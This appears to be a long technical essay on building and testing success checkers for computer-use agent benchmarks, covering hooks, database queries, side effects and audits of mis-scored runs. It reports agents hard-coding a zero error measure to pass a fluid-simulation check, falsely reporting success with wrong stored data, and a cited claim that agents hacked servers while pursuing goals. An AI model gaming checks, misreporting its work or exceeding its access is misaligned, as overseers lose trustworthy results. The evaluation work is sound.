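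A query can still look in the wrong place. In one OpenComputer task, the agent had to import three photographs into the photo program darktable, tag them and give them star ratings. darktable stores the names of tags in one database file and the links between tags and photographs in another. A correct query has to combine them:

```
open "library.db"
attach "data.db" as names

SELECT names.tags.name
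FROM tagged_images
JOIN names.tags ON names.tags.id = tagged_images.tagid
WHERE tagged_images.imgid = 1
```

The original module looked for both in library.db. The table of tag names wasn't there, so the database returned an error, which the module treated as a failed check. It marked four of the task's ten criteria as failed, although the agent had met them all. An endpoint should therefore return a separate result when it can't carry out a check, so nobody mistakes a broken query for an agent's failure.

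OpenComputer also reads saved files and accessibility data where those are the most reliable source. Its results therefore support using a mix of methods chosen for each application, but can't show how well querying running programs would work on its own.

#### The recording task as a query

OBS accepts requests from other programs over a network connection, and one of these requests returns the current recording status. A checker could send it after the agent stops:

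```
status = obs.request("recording status")
passed = status.active
```

This is much simpler than the Frida hook and doesn't require searching OBS's source code. It is the better choice when the instruction is just to start recording.

The hook is more useful when the agent has to test the recording shortcut, because the test recording may end before the final check. A builder could poll the status every second, but could still miss a very short recording.

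### Reading the databases of phone apps

AndroidWorld's checkers get their data through the Android Debug Bridge (adb), which lets a computer control and inspect an Android device. Rawles and colleagues describe a calendar check that looks for an event with the required date, time, title, description and duration, and a text message check that searches the messaging database for the phone number and the text.

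Some database checks look for rows that the agent should have added or deleted. A strict version for the calendar task might be:

```
before = read_table(phone, "calendar", "events")
run_agent()
after = read_table(phone, "calendar", "events")

passed = (rows_added(before, after) == [required_event]
          and rows_removed(before, after) == [])
```

This comparison also catches side effects. It would fail an agent that created the right event twice, or one that created it but also deleted an unrelated appointment. A check that only looked for the required event would pass both agents.

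The score for a compound task combines several pieces of evidence. In one AndroidWorld task, the agent creates a note and sends its contents by text message, earning half the credit for the file and half for the message.

AndroidWorld randomly chooses names, dates and other task details for each run, and passes the same values to the instruction and the check. The check therefore has to work for any valid value. Writing it takes more effort than writing one fixed answer, but an agent can't succeed by memorising the expected result.

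AndroidWorld also uses its access to prepare each task. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) describes how the benchmark clears databases and inserts the entries that a task needs. The paper also notes that AndroidWorld does not automatically check in advance that every random combination is possible and requires the agent to do something.

Android normally prevents apps from reading each other's private data, so a checker needs more access than an ordinary app has. Rawles and colleagues get that access by using an emulator, a simulated phone running on a computer. They keep the Android and app versions the same for every task, and reset the clock to the same minute in October 2023 before each one. They also chose apps that store their data on the device and don't require a login. If an app kept its data on a company's server, its local database might be incomplete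 or out of date.

### What source code is needed for

Of the five routes, only rebuilding an application always requires its source code.

| Route | Is source code necessary? | How source code helps |
|---|---|---|
| Frida hook | No | Shows which function to hook and what its arguments mean, and allows a build with debug information |
| Injected code | Usually not, if the application accepts add-ons or scripts | Reveals internal functions and events missing from the documentation |
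| Rebuilt application | Yes | Makes the route possible |
| State query | No, if a suitable interface or readable database exists | Explains undocumented values and shows when they change |
| Phone database | No | Explains what each table and field contains |

MCPWorld is therefore limited to open-source applications more because of its annotation procedure than because of Frida. The annotators started from the source code. Without it, they would have had to find the right function another way, such as by using Frida to count how often a program calls each function. A builder could compare the counts from a run that starts a recording with those from a run that doesn't, and examine the functions that appear only in the first. That could work, but it would take longer, and the builder would be less sure what the chosen function does in unusual cases.

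Yan and colleagues also had another reason to restrict their benchmark to open-source software. They wanted to be able to add functions for agents to call, and an application is easier to modify with its source code. This is a sensible choice for their benchmark, but it doesn't mean that every checker that reads application internals needs open-source software.

OpenComputer and AndroidWorld are only partial evidence for how well the other routes work on closed software. OpenComputer includes the note-taking program Obsidian, whose source code isn't public. But the example Wei and colleagues publish checks folders, notes, tags and links, all of which Obsidian stores in ordinary text files. Because the example relies on an open file format, it may be weak evidence for programs that keep their data in a private format. AndroidWorld's apps are all either open-source or part of Android. Builders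 who want to test a closed application should look for a documented interface or a readable database before they commit to any tasks.

### When a checker changes the application

Code injected into an application can slow it down or change what it does. The delay from a single hook is usually too short to notice when, for example, OBS starts a recording. According to an estimate in Frida's documentation, a hook on an iPhone 5S, a phone from 2013, adds about 6 microseconds per call if it runs only at the start of a function, and about 11 if it also runs at the end.

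The overhead matters if the program calls the hooked function very often. At 11 microseconds per call, hooking a function called 60 times a second adds less than a millisecond of work each second. Hooking one called 100,000 times a second adds 1.1 seconds, which is more than a single thread can do. Builders can avoid this by hooking an event that happens less often, leaving out whichever half of the hook they don't need, or writing the hook in C.

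A slow application could also distort a comparison between agents. MCPWorld stops each attempt after 300 seconds. Timeouts accounted for 18.64% of failures among agents restricted to the graphical interface and none among agents restricted to MCP. A hook that noticeably slowed the interface would therefore be more likely to cause failures among the graphical-interface agents than among the MCP agents.

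Mistakes in a hook can do more direct damage, because Frida scripts can overwrite a function's arguments and return value as well as read them. A script can also run code on one of the application's threads, but Frida's documentation advises extreme caution because the thread may be in the middle of a delicate operation. For example, if the thread holds a lock that the added code tries to acquire, the application could freeze. Even Frida's tool for reading SQLite databases opens them with write access unless the script requests read-only access.

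Injected Python or JavaScript has similar problems. In the earlier wrapper example, suppose Anki creates the deck but the wrapper's reporting line raises an error. The error would pass back to Anki, which might behave as if it had failed to create the deck. A wrapper should catch its own errors and record them separately. It should also do as little work as possible, since code that runs on the interface's thread can freeze the window.

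Some programs behave differently when they detect a debugger. Linux allows only one tracer per process, and lolcads' *Make Frida Great Again* (2022) gives an example of a program that exploits this limit. The program makes a tracing request, which fails if a debugger is already attached, and behaves harmlessly if the request fails. This trick is mainly a concern in malware analysis, but commercial applications with tamper protection could cause similar trouble. Loading Frida as a library avoids attaching through ptrace, though a program can look for Frida in other ways.

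A rebuilt application may also differ from the version that people use, because of its compiler settings or the added server. Querying an application's state usually interferes less than rebuilding it, but can still change how it runs. A browser may need a special start-up option before it accepts debugging requests, and a long database query can delay the application's own writes.

Builders can check for these effects by replaying the same actions with and without the instrumentation and comparing the final states and the time taken. MCPWorld's annotators recorded themselves completing every task, so they had suitable material for this test, but Yan and colleagues don't report running it.

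## Choosing which internal signal counts as success

A builder who can read an application's internals can usually choose from several signals, which can give different results for the same run. For example, a function may run without having its intended effect, or an agent may produce that effect without calling the function. The choice of signal therefore determines which correct runs the checker fails and which wrong runs it passes.

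### Three signals for one message

One MCPWorld task uses the chat program Zulip, which divides messages into channels and each channel into topics. The agent must send a given message to a given topic. Zulip's developer guide *Sending messages* explains what happens when a person sends a message in a browser.

1. The person presses send, and the browser checks the draft.
2. The browser displays the message immediately and sends a request to the server.
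3. The server validates the request and stores the message in its database.
4. The server notifies everyone's clients and returns a success response. The sender's browser replaces its provisional copy with the stored message and adds a timestamp.

A hook on the browser's send function fires too early, because the function runs and the message appears on screen even if the network is down. According to Zulip's *Verify your message was successfully sent*, the timestamp shows that a message reached the server. A screenshot judge could easily overlook a missing timestamp. The hook also never fires for an agent that calls Zulip's programming interface, because those calls go straight to the server.

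The server's confirmation shows that the message arrived. Zulip's *Send a message* gives examples in which a successful response contains the new message's ID and a request to a nonexistent channel returns an error. But the successful response doesn't repeat the channel, topic or text, so a checker that relied on it alone would pass an agent that sent the wrong words to the wrong topic, or one that sent the right message and then deleted it.

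The checker can instead query the topic for the message after the agent stops. This works whether the agent clicks through the interface or calls the API, and it passes an agent that fixed a typo by editing the message. But the message might have been there before the run. Zulip also lets users edit old messages and move them between topics, so an agent could produce a match without sending anything.

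| Signal | Wrong runs it can pass | Correct runs it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The browser called the send function | The message never reached the server | The agent called the server directly |
| The server confirmed a message | Wrong text or topic, or a message deleted later | The checker watches only the browser's responses, and the agent used another client |
| The message exists in the topic | An old, moved or duplicate message | The checker looks too early, or compares the typed text with Zulip's formatted version |

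For this task, the best check compares the topic before and after the run and requires exactly one new message, with the right sender and text. The same check would be wrong for another MCPWorld task, in which the agent schedules a message for later, because that message shouldn't be in the topic yet when the agent stops.

### Routes that a hook misses

A check is path-dependent if its verdict depends on how the agent reached the result. Moving the Zulip hook from the browser to the server removes one such dependence, because the same server function stores the message whether it arrives through a browser request or a direct call.

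A badly placed hook can even give different results for two agents that both click through the interface. Suppose the hook is in the Zulip browser function that updates the provisional copy of a message after the server confirms it. The browser makes a provisional copy only if it can format the message correctly and the message belongs in the current view, so an agent that sent the message while viewing a different channel would probably never trigger the hook.

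WebArena Verified, a corrected version of the WebArena web benchmark, has the same fault because it detects success on some tasks by a request that the browser sends. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes Baya, an agent that operates websites through a programming interface. Baya can create a requested post in the forum program Postmill, but the browser sends no request, so the evaluator can't detect the post. WebArena's older checks, which examine the agent's answer or the website's resulting state, work both for Baya and for agents that use the browser.

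### Key steps and shortcuts

Whether an agent gets credit for MCPWorld's key steps also depends on how it does the task. In one VS Code task, the agent must set the font size in a settings file and save it. An agent with a shell, a program that runs typed commands, can write the file without opening it in the editor. If opening the file is one of the task's two key steps, the agent completes the task but loses credit for that step.

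Yan and colleagues allow such shortcuts deliberately, and their results suggest that agents took them. In the hybrid setting, where the agent could click, call MCP functions and use a shell, it completed 75.12% of tasks but only 69.63% of key steps. Let s be the success rate, and let a and b be the average shares of key steps completed in successful and failed runs. Then

key-step completion = s × a + (1 − s) × b

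If failed runs completed no key steps, successful runs completed an average of 0.6963 / 0.7512, or about 93%, of theirs. That is the highest possible average, so successful runs missed at least 7% of their key steps on average. If failed runs completed half of theirs, successful runs missed about 24%.

This calculation assumes that the published figure is an average over runs, as its definition suggests. If it pools all key steps instead, hard tasks with many steps could lower it even if no successful agent skipped anything. The agent may also have completed some of the steps counted as missed in a way the hook didn't detect.

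Yan and colleagues suggest that shortcuts explain a gap between the two measures when the agent had MCP functions and a shell but couldn't click. However, their overall results for that setting show the opposite gap, with the agent completing 59.78% of key steps and 53.23% of tasks. The agent may still have taken shortcuts, but partial progress in failed runs would have hidden their effect on the scores.

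There is a case for scoring an agent's steps as well as its final result. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) divides more than 300 long tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and includes human judgments of individual steps. The paper cites an OpenAI security incident as evidence that strong agents can hack other companies' servers while pursuing a goal. A check on the final result could miss this. That risk justifies penalising forbidden actions, but not penalising an agent for skipping an unnecessary step. Yet most existing evaluators of agents' steps rely on a single reference path, according to *DynSTEER* (2026).

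*DynaRev* (2026), a benchmark in which the user revises the goal partway through a task, has a useful rule that each milestone should be one a successful agent would naturally have to reach, whatever pages it visits or buttons it presses. In the font-size task, "the file contains the new size" meets this rule, but "the editor opened the file" doesn't. *OSWORLD 2.0* compares the final state with all of a task's checkpoints, so it doesn't require steps to happen in a set order, but it can't credit a step that leaves no trace in that state.

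### Tasks worded to fit the checker

A builder can also deal with path dependence by rewriting the instruction to permit only one route, as in seven of MCPWorld's 24 FreeCAD tasks. In one, the agent makes an eight-sided prism with a round hole through its centre. It must create the prism as an "additive prism", a feature that adds material to a part, and the hole as a "subtractive cylinder", a feature that removes material. The instruction forbids making two separate shapes and subtracting one from the other (a Boolean cut), although this could produce the same solid.

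The instruction follows each feature's name with "typeid", FreeCAD's term for the label that records an object's type. The checker therefore probably looks for those labels, and a Boolean cut would leave different ones.

A checker could measure the solid instead. If the prism's corners lie on a circle of radius R, its height is h and the hole's radius is r, the volume should be

V = (2√2 R² − πr²) h

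With R = 20 mm, h = 10 mm and r = 5 mm, the volume is about 10,528 cubic millimetres. A check on volume alone would pass an agent that put the hole off-centre. A stricter check would subtract the agent's solid from a reference solid, then subtract the reference from the agent's, and require almost no volume to remain in either case. It would accept both methods, but it would take more work to write and would have to allow for a correct part in a different position.

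The restriction makes the checker's verdict defensible, because an agent that uses a Boolean cut has disobeyed the instruction. But the task then partly tests whether the agent obeys a rule that may exist only because of the checker. One of the seven tasks is to round the edges of a cube, and a ban on Boolean cuts has little to do with that job. The builders may have copied the sentence from one task to the next.

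It is fair to require a particular method when the method affects something the user would care about. *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026) describes an edited workbook that passed checks on recalculation and chart data but failed two checks on its formulas. The agent's operator said it failed because the agent had replaced formulas with fixed numbers. Such a workbook looks right until somebody changes the source data. One of the failed checks tested whether the formula responded to such a change, and that is a better test than requiring a particular sequence of clicks.

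Requiring particular FreeCAD features might be justified in the same way if a designer needed to adjust the hole later. The checker could then change the radius and test whether the part updated. A Boolean cut might also pass that check, and then there would be no reason to forbid it.

Requiring a particular method is also fair when the method is the purpose of the task, such as testing a recording shortcut in OBS by pressing it, or when it includes a safeguard. *Trace2World* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Chinese app Meituan, which asks for confirmation before it turns off quick payment. A reconstructed version of the app turned the setting off at the first tap but passed a check on the final value. The fault was in the copied app rather than in an agent, but the same check would also fail to show whether an agent had obtained a required confirmation.

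### A write that never happened

*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) is a clear example of a checker that treats a request as proof that the requested change happened. It has 300 tasks on a simulated hospital record system. Half ask for information, and half require an action, such as ordering a test. The record server takes about 90 seconds to start, so to avoid restarting it for each task, the benchmark sends it only requests that read data. When an agent tries to change a record, the benchmark's software checks that the request is valid JSON, a common data format, and reports success to the agent.

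*Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, September 2026), an audit, traced how that report affects the scores. It found that the agent receives the message "POST request accepted and executed successfully", although no code in the benchmark performs the write. The grader uses the same message to decide which of the agent's requests to grade. It scores 60 of the 150 action tasks entirely from the transcript. For the other 90 it also reads the server's data, but still takes the write from the transcript instead of reading it back from the record.

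The published success rates on action tasks therefore measure whether the agent composed the expected request, and no patient's record changed in any of the runs. The rates range from 0% to 71.33% across twelve models.

Jiang and colleagues do disclose the design, and they describe the checks as sanity checks on the contents of requests. Composing the right request is probably also most of the difficulty in these tasks. Bellibatlu and colleagues object less to the missing write than to the false message agents receive, and don't claim that it made any particular published score wrong.

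Even so, the design could pass an order that a real server might reject, such as valid JSON that lacks a required field. It could also fail a careful agent that read the record back, found no order, and sent the order again or reported that it had failed. *PhysicianBench* (2026), a later clinical benchmark, avoids these problems by giving every task its own record server, where the agent's requests create real entries.

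Bellibatlu and colleagues found similar mismatches in AgentDojo, a security benchmark for agents. Its car-rental tool omits the end time from the stored booking but includes it in the success message. None of the benchmark's tasks uses that tool, but at least 5 of its 25 state-changing tools differ from their descriptions.

A hook has the same weakness if it accepts a function's return value and nobody has checked that the value matches what the function did. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026), which scores agents by comparing databases before and after each run, has the rule "The agent's account is never evidence." Builders should be nearly as cautious about success messages from tools.

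### Changes nobody asked for

Side effects like the duplicate calendar event described earlier occur in practice. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) reports a run in ServiceNow, a system for managing office and IT work, in which the agent created two problem records when the task called for one. The run passed because the validator checked only that a matching record existed.

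*LegacyWorld* (Reintjes, Chand et al., 2026) applies a stricter rule to 28 Windows workflows, including tasks in dental and clinical software. When a task changes data, the intended change must occur and no other monitored file, database row or application state may change unexpectedly. A failed run normally counts as valid if it leaves the monitored state unchanged. Combining these checks with the agent's own report of success or failure gives four outcomes: valid success, invalid success, valid failure and invalid failure.

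The agents rank differently depending on whether success means completing workflows or avoiding invalid outcomes. With expert-written instructions, GPT-5.4 never produced an invalid outcome, but it completed only one workflow. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 22 and had three invalid outcomes, while Kimi K2.5 completed 12 and had ten. Each agent attempted each workflow only once with these instructions, so small differences mean little.

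In one run, an agent reported that it had added a patient to the dental software DSWin, but the stored insurance number was 4212505 instead of 1234567890. This is an invalid success, and so is a wrong answer to a lookup, even if the agent changed nothing.

Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, apply a similar rule to entire databases behind replicas of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. Their checker finds every record that a run added, deleted or modified. Each change must match one that the task expects or affect only ignored fields, such as timestamps. Any other change fails the task. Expected changes also have a count, so a duplicate fails. A similar rule for Zulip might be:

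```
expected:
    one added message
        channel == "general"
        topic == "lunch"
        text == "Meet at noon"
ignored fields: timestamps
any other change: fail
```

This rule would fail every correct agent if it were applied to Zulip's whole database. Besides the message, Zulip normally stores a row for each recipient, with details such as whether that person has read it. The builder has to permit those rows too. An agent that clicks through the interface may also mark older messages as read when it opens the channel, while an agent that calls the server directly leaves them unread. If the checker treated marking those messages as read as an unwanted change, it would penalise agents for clicking.

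Badly written permissions can also make the checker report damage that never occurred. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) warns against identifying a record by a field that the task changes. Suppose an agent has to close a ticket, and the checker permits changes only to tickets whose final status is "open". After a correct run the status is "closed", so the checker reports an unauthorised change. The checker should identify the ticket by its permanent ID instead.

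The task author first has to decide what the agent may do. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that a task should specify which objects and fields the agent may edit and whether it may notify anyone. Comparing two snapshots can't fully enforce those limits. If an agent posts a message in the wrong channel, notices the mistake and deletes the message, the final list of messages may be correct even though Zulip has already emailed people. To catch this, the checker would need to record the event.

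### Saving on the agent's behalf

OpenComputer's automatic save can credit an agent that forgot to save, but it has a reasonable purpose. Wei and colleagues score a task by the share of its checks that pass, and several checks may read the same file. Without the automatic save, an agent that forgot to save could fail all of those checks, and its score would no longer reflect how well it had edited the document. This wouldn't justify an automatic save in most of MCPWorld's FreeCAD tasks, where the instructions include saving.

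An automatic save could also harm a correct run. If the agent saved the right version and then tried something else without saving, the test software might overwrite the good file with the unsaved changes.

A builder can avoid both errors by copying the files before the automatic save and running the checks on both versions. If only the later version passes, the agent made the edits but didn't save them. The benchmark should fail that run if the instruction mentioned saving. Otherwise, it can give credit for the edits and report the missing save separately.

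### Combining events and final states

The choice of check should depend on the instruction. If the instruction describes a result, the checker should base its verdict on the final state, and event checks can help explain a failure. If it requires something to happen along the way, such as creating a deck before deleting it, the checker also needs to confirm that event.

When a task needs both a hook and a final query, they must check the same object. If the hook records that Zulip stored message 42, the final query should look up message 42. Otherwise, an agent could send the wrong message and pass because an older message had the right text.

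For tasks that ask for a lasting result, disagreements between the two checks are informative.

| Event recorded | Final state correct | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The agent did the task | Pass if both concern the same object and no forbidden change occurred |
| Yes | No | The action failed, had the wrong content, or the agent undid it | Fail, once any delayed writes have finished |
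| No | Yes | The agent took another route, or the state was already correct | Pass if the state is new and the instruction allows other routes, then repair the hook |
| No | No | The agent didn't do the task | Fail, unless the application stopped responding to the checker |

Event checks are also the right way to enforce a ban on irreversible actions, such as sending an email. A run that breaks the ban should fail even if the agent later restores the data. For a required result, the checker should allow a fixed time for the state to appear.

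## Testing the checker before trusting its scores

A checker's builder can test it before any agent attempts the benchmark by giving it runs whose correct verdicts are already known, then fixing it if it gets any wrong. Once agents have attempted the tasks, people can grade a sample of their runs without seeing the checker's verdicts. Comparing their grades with those verdicts catches cases the builder didn't foresee, such as an agent completing a task by an unusual but valid route.

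### Runs with known verdicts

The most systematic version of the first test comes from Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*. Veritas has an AI agent write checkers for tasks that lack them. To judge the results, they needed existing checkers that they could trust, so they tested those first. Where a task came with a known solution, they derived four kinds of run from it:

- The reference run follows the known solution and must pass.
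- The do-nothing run must fail.
- A near miss leaves out one step, or changes one value to a neighbouring one, and must fail.
- An equivalent run adds something harmless, such as an extra request that only reads data, and must pass.

A benchmark for computer-use agents needs more varied equivalent runs than this, because its agents may click, call functions or do both. Take the Zulip task of sending "Meet at noon" to the topic "lunch". A builder could perform these runs by hand:

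| Test run | Correct verdict | Fault that a wrong verdict would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Send the message by clicking | Pass | The checker doesn't work at all |
| Send it through Zulip's programming interface | Pass | The checker depends on the browser |
| Send it with a typo, then edit it | Pass | The checker reads the text too early |
| Do nothing | Fail | The required message was there before the run |
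| Type the message without sending it | Fail | The checker accepts a draft |
| Send it to the topic "dinner" | Fail | The checker ignores the topic |
| Send it twice | Fail | The checker looks for a match but doesn't count matches |
| Move an old message with the same text into the topic | Fail | The checker doesn't require a new message |

A set of test runs can be too weak, so Zhang and colleagues set five requirements for it. These include that the reference run must pass, and that the set must contain runs that the checker accepts and runs that it rejects. Deleting any one condition from the checker must also change the verdict on at least one run. For example, if the builder deletes the Zulip checker's topic condition, the "dinner" run should now pass. If no verdict changes, the set needs another near miss.

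When a verdict differs from the expected one, a person must decide whether the run or the checker is at fault, and may not drop the run. Finally, three repetitions must give the same verdicts. This condition matters most when a model gives the verdict. When an audit of MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, ran the benchmark's model judge twice on the same input with the model's randomness set to zero, the verdict changed on 72 of 500 tasks. Repetition could also expose a program check that sometimes runs before a delayed write has finished.

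### Building the end state directly

Performing every wrong run by hand is slow. *What Memory Do GUI Agents Really Need?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by constructing the end states directly. Its benchmark, DataScope, has 96 task instances in 14 phone apps. The agent must act on every entry that fits the instruction and leave similar entries alone, so a checker has to detect both missed entries and extra ones.

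For each task, a language model generated several versions of the data that a run might leave behind. One showed complete success. Others lacked a required change, included changes to entries outside the task, skipped the work in one app or contained wrong values. The team loaded each version into the simulated phone, as if an agent had just finished, and ran the checker. Each version had an expected result for complete success and for two partial scores. If any result differed from what was expected, someone corrected the checker by hand and ran all the versions again.

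This method also tests partial credit. But a constructed end state contains no events, so it can't test a hook that checks for them. To test one, the builder has to replay actions in the live application. The MCPWorld annotators' recordings could supply the correct runs, but someone would still have to create the incorrect ones.

Another weakness is that language models helped write both DataScope's checkers and its wrong end states. If the models misread an instruction in the same way when writing both, the checker would still pass its test. A person who hasn't seen the checker's code should therefore add a few wrong runs.

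### Suspecting the checker first

People who build checkers tend to blame the agent for an unexpected failure. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) logged 28 defects while building and auditing checkers for 23 programming tasks. They had first blamed the model for all but one. Twenty-four of the defects made a checker reject correct work, and two made it accept incorrect work.

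These were coding tasks rather than computer-use tasks, but the three recommended habits carry over. The first is to confirm that the method a task prescribes can reach the passing threshold. The second is to investigate when independent solutions agree with each other but not with the checker. If a clicking agent and an MCP agent leave the same final state and both fail, that is a reason to inspect the checker, although both agents may have misread the instruction.

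The third habit is to recompute any measurement that an agent reports about its own work. One task asked for a program that simulates fluid flow. A 134-line program with no simulation grid just evaluated formulas printed in the task description and reported a hard-coded error measure of zero. It earned a full pass after one output field was renamed.

### Tasks that an idle agent can pass

The do-nothing run takes the least effort of these tests, and it exposes serious faults. Zhang and colleagues applied their procedure to 146 airline and banking tasks from tau2-bench, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database. The benchmark's checker can compare the final database with the one a reference run produces.

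The checker judged every test run correctly on 89 tasks. The other 57 tasks, or 39%, had weak checks. On 33 of them, the checker rejected the do-nothing run but accepted at least one near miss, and on average it caught only 53% of a task's near misses. On the remaining 24, the reference run changed nothing in the database, so a do-nothing run passed the database comparison. That comparison was the only check that counted towards the score on 23 of those 24 tasks, so an agent that did nothing received full marks.

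The checker could already compare the whole database, so deeper access to the same data would not help. In tasks like these, the agent may need to refuse the customer's request, and then the evidence is in what it looked up and said. OSWorld's impossible tasks avoid this fault because an agent that does nothing gets no credit on them.

None of the 146 checks rejected an equivalent run, so every faulty check was too lenient. The checkers in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional computer work, also erred mostly by being too lenient. Zhang and colleagues had a language model read the code of 82 checkers and write test runs against them. Running these tests confirmed that the checkers for 27 tasks accepted a wrong run or rejected a correct one. The checker for one task, which involves loading transaction data, compares only five totals, so it gives full marks even if every transaction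 belongs to an "unknown customer".

The model was much better at suggesting possible faults than at judging whether they were real. It reported 723, of which 158 survived a second model's attempt to refute them. The team could test 70 of those by execution and confirmed 36. Most of the other tests were inconclusive because the reference solution didn't reach full marks in the team's set-up.

Checkers written by AI had the opposite tendency and often rejected correct work. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Veritas produced checkers that rejected the do-nothing run on 97% of tasks but accepted the reference solution on only 45%. A builder who uses a language model to write checks should therefore put extra effort into testing them on alternative correct runs. Near misses may be more useful for testing checks written by hand.

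### OpenComputer's comparison with human verdicts

Constructed runs reveal particular faults, but they can't show how often a checker errs on the runs that agents produce. Wei and colleagues measured this on 120 OpenComputer runs, using human verdicts for comparison. Their program checks and screenshot judge used the same checklist.

The program checks matched the human verdict on 113 tasks (94%), and the judge matched it on 95 (79%). The 95% confidence intervals are about 88–97% for the checks and 71–85% for the judge, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

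The two methods were closer on individual checklist items, at 97.3% and 92.2%. The gap is wider for whole tasks because each task has about seven items, and an error on one can reverse the verdict. If errors were independent and any error made the verdict wrong, the methods would judge about 83% and 57% of tasks correctly. Both did better than that, probably because errors cluster in the same runs and because an error on one item doesn't change the verdict when the task fails on another.

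This is the best direct evidence that reading application state is more accurate than judging screenshots, but it has gaps. Wei and colleagues don't state how many people graded each run or whether the graders knew the other verdicts. They also excluded the 17 tasks that programs could not fully check, which removed some of the cases where a visual judge might have done better. Many of OpenComputer's checks read saved files, so the result supports program checks in general and doesn't test hooks.

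### Repairing checkers with a model's help

The 94% figure describes OpenComputer's checkers after repair. Before the repairs, agreement with people on the same 120 tasks was 85.2%. (That figure matches no whole number of tasks out of 120, so it may be slightly off.)

Wei and colleagues made the repairs with 450 fairly simple calibration tasks, chosen because a strong agent should be able to complete most of them. They ran the agent once on each task and froze the resulting state. A model judge and the checker each graded the run criterion by criterion. Another step compared their grades and attributed each disagreement to the agent or the checker. When the checker was at fault, the system could change the checker's code or documentation and run it again on the same frozen state, up to three times. It could not change the run, the task or the expected outcome.

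The judge and the checker disagreed on 159 of the 450 tasks. The system traced 76 of those disagreements to faults in the checker, such as the darktable query that searched the wrong database. It repaired 68 of them: 47 in the first round, 15 in the second and 6 in the third. Agreement with people rose to 94.1%.

All these checkers had already passed unit tests and tests on the live applications, yet calibration still found 76 faults, with about one task in six exposing an error. Tests that a builder writes alongside a checker tend to share its assumptions, such as which database holds the tags. An agent's run tests those assumptions against the application's actual behaviour.

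The method only finds faults that make the judge and the checker disagree, so it misses a fault when both are wrong about a run. A mistaken judge could also lead the system to break a working check, and the screenshot judge in the main comparison differed from people on a fifth of the tasks. The rise in human agreement is reassuring because it doesn't depend on the judge's opinion. Builders who copy the method should have a person approve each repair, then rerun the near misses to check that the repair hasn't made the checker too lenient.

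### An audit of 150 recorded failures

People can also review runs that a benchmark has already scored. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, July 2026) audited 150 published runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. The benchmarks were OSWorld; WebArena; VisualWebArena, which adds tasks that depend on images; WorkArena, which has office tasks in ServiceNow; and AssistantBench, whose questions require searching the live web.

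Two language models independently graded all 150 runs. Two groups of people then graded 104 of those runs without seeing the models' answers or each other's. The 104 were all 74 runs on which the models had disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure, and 30 on which they had agreed. Nobody reviewed the other 46 runs. A task counted as broken if nobody could have completed it as released.

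| Benchmark | What its checker reads | Failures audited | False negatives | Broken tasks | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final state of the machine and its applications | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | Answers, web addresses and page contents | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | The same, with visual checks | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | ServiceNow records and fields | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
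| AssistantBench | The agent's answer | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

Problems with the benchmarks caused 23 of the 150 failures (15.3%). One WebArena agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, but the text-matching check rejected its answer. One OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery information. On AssistantBench, agents ran into broken search engines and tests meant to block automated visitors.

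#### How much 0 out of 24 proves

WorkArena's clean result looks like good news for checkers that read application records. But 24 runs is a small sample. If a share u of its recorded failures were really wrong, the chance of finding none in 24 would be (1 − u) to the power of 24. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

So up to about 12% of WorkArena's recorded failures could be wrong, not far below the 14% false negatives found for OSWorld. If the one unclear run was also a false negative, the upper bound rises to about 18%.

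The comparison between benchmarks is also confounded. WorkArena's office tasks may have fewer acceptable solutions than OSWorld's. OSWorld reads application state too, so access to state can't fully explain the difference. Most of OSWorld's eight false negatives came from checks that recognised too few valid solutions.

Dong and colleagues audited only runs scored as failures, so they could not find false positives like the one involving the duplicate ServiceNow record described earlier.

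#### How reliable the graders were

Human verdicts need checking as well. On the 104 runs that everyone graded, the two groups of people gave the same verdict 85.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.59. The share of runs that a grader considered wrongly scored ranged from 7.7% for one model to 20.2% for one group of people. These runs were deliberately harder than average, so agreement on a random sample would probably be higher. Even so, two checkers whose results are a few points apart may differ less than two careful people do.

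The graders also need good evidence. When Dong and colleagues withheld the screenshots, one model found 8 false negatives instead of 14 and the other found 6 instead of 10. Errors are therefore hard to find in a benchmark released with only final scores and action logs.

### From audited runs to error rates

The audit gives the share of recorded failures that were really successes. This isn't the same as the false-negative rate used earlier, which is the share of correct runs that the checker fails. To convert one into the other, let S be the measured score, m the share of recorded failures that were correct, and w the share of recorded passes that were wrong. Then

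true success rate = S(1 − w) + (1 − S)m

false-negative rate = (1 − S)m / true success rate

Suppose an audit finds that 14% of the runs the checker failed were actually correct (m) and that none of the runs it passed were wrong (w). If an agent's measured score is 60%, its true success rate is 65.6%, and the checker wrongly fails about 9% of the agent's correct runs. If the measured score is 20%, the true rate is 31.2%, and the checker wrongly fails about 36% of the correct runs. The checker's error rates can't be calculated from an audit that reports m without the agent's score or that doesn't review the passed runs.

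*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, February 2026) reports all three numbers for one agent. The team reviewed runs on 361 tasks from OSWorld-Verified, the repaired version of OSWorld. They checked every run that the benchmark's scripts had passed and found no false positives. Two researchers then reviewed the failures of an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. One found 37 false negatives and the other 35, and they agreed on 34. Where they disagreed, the script's verdict stood.

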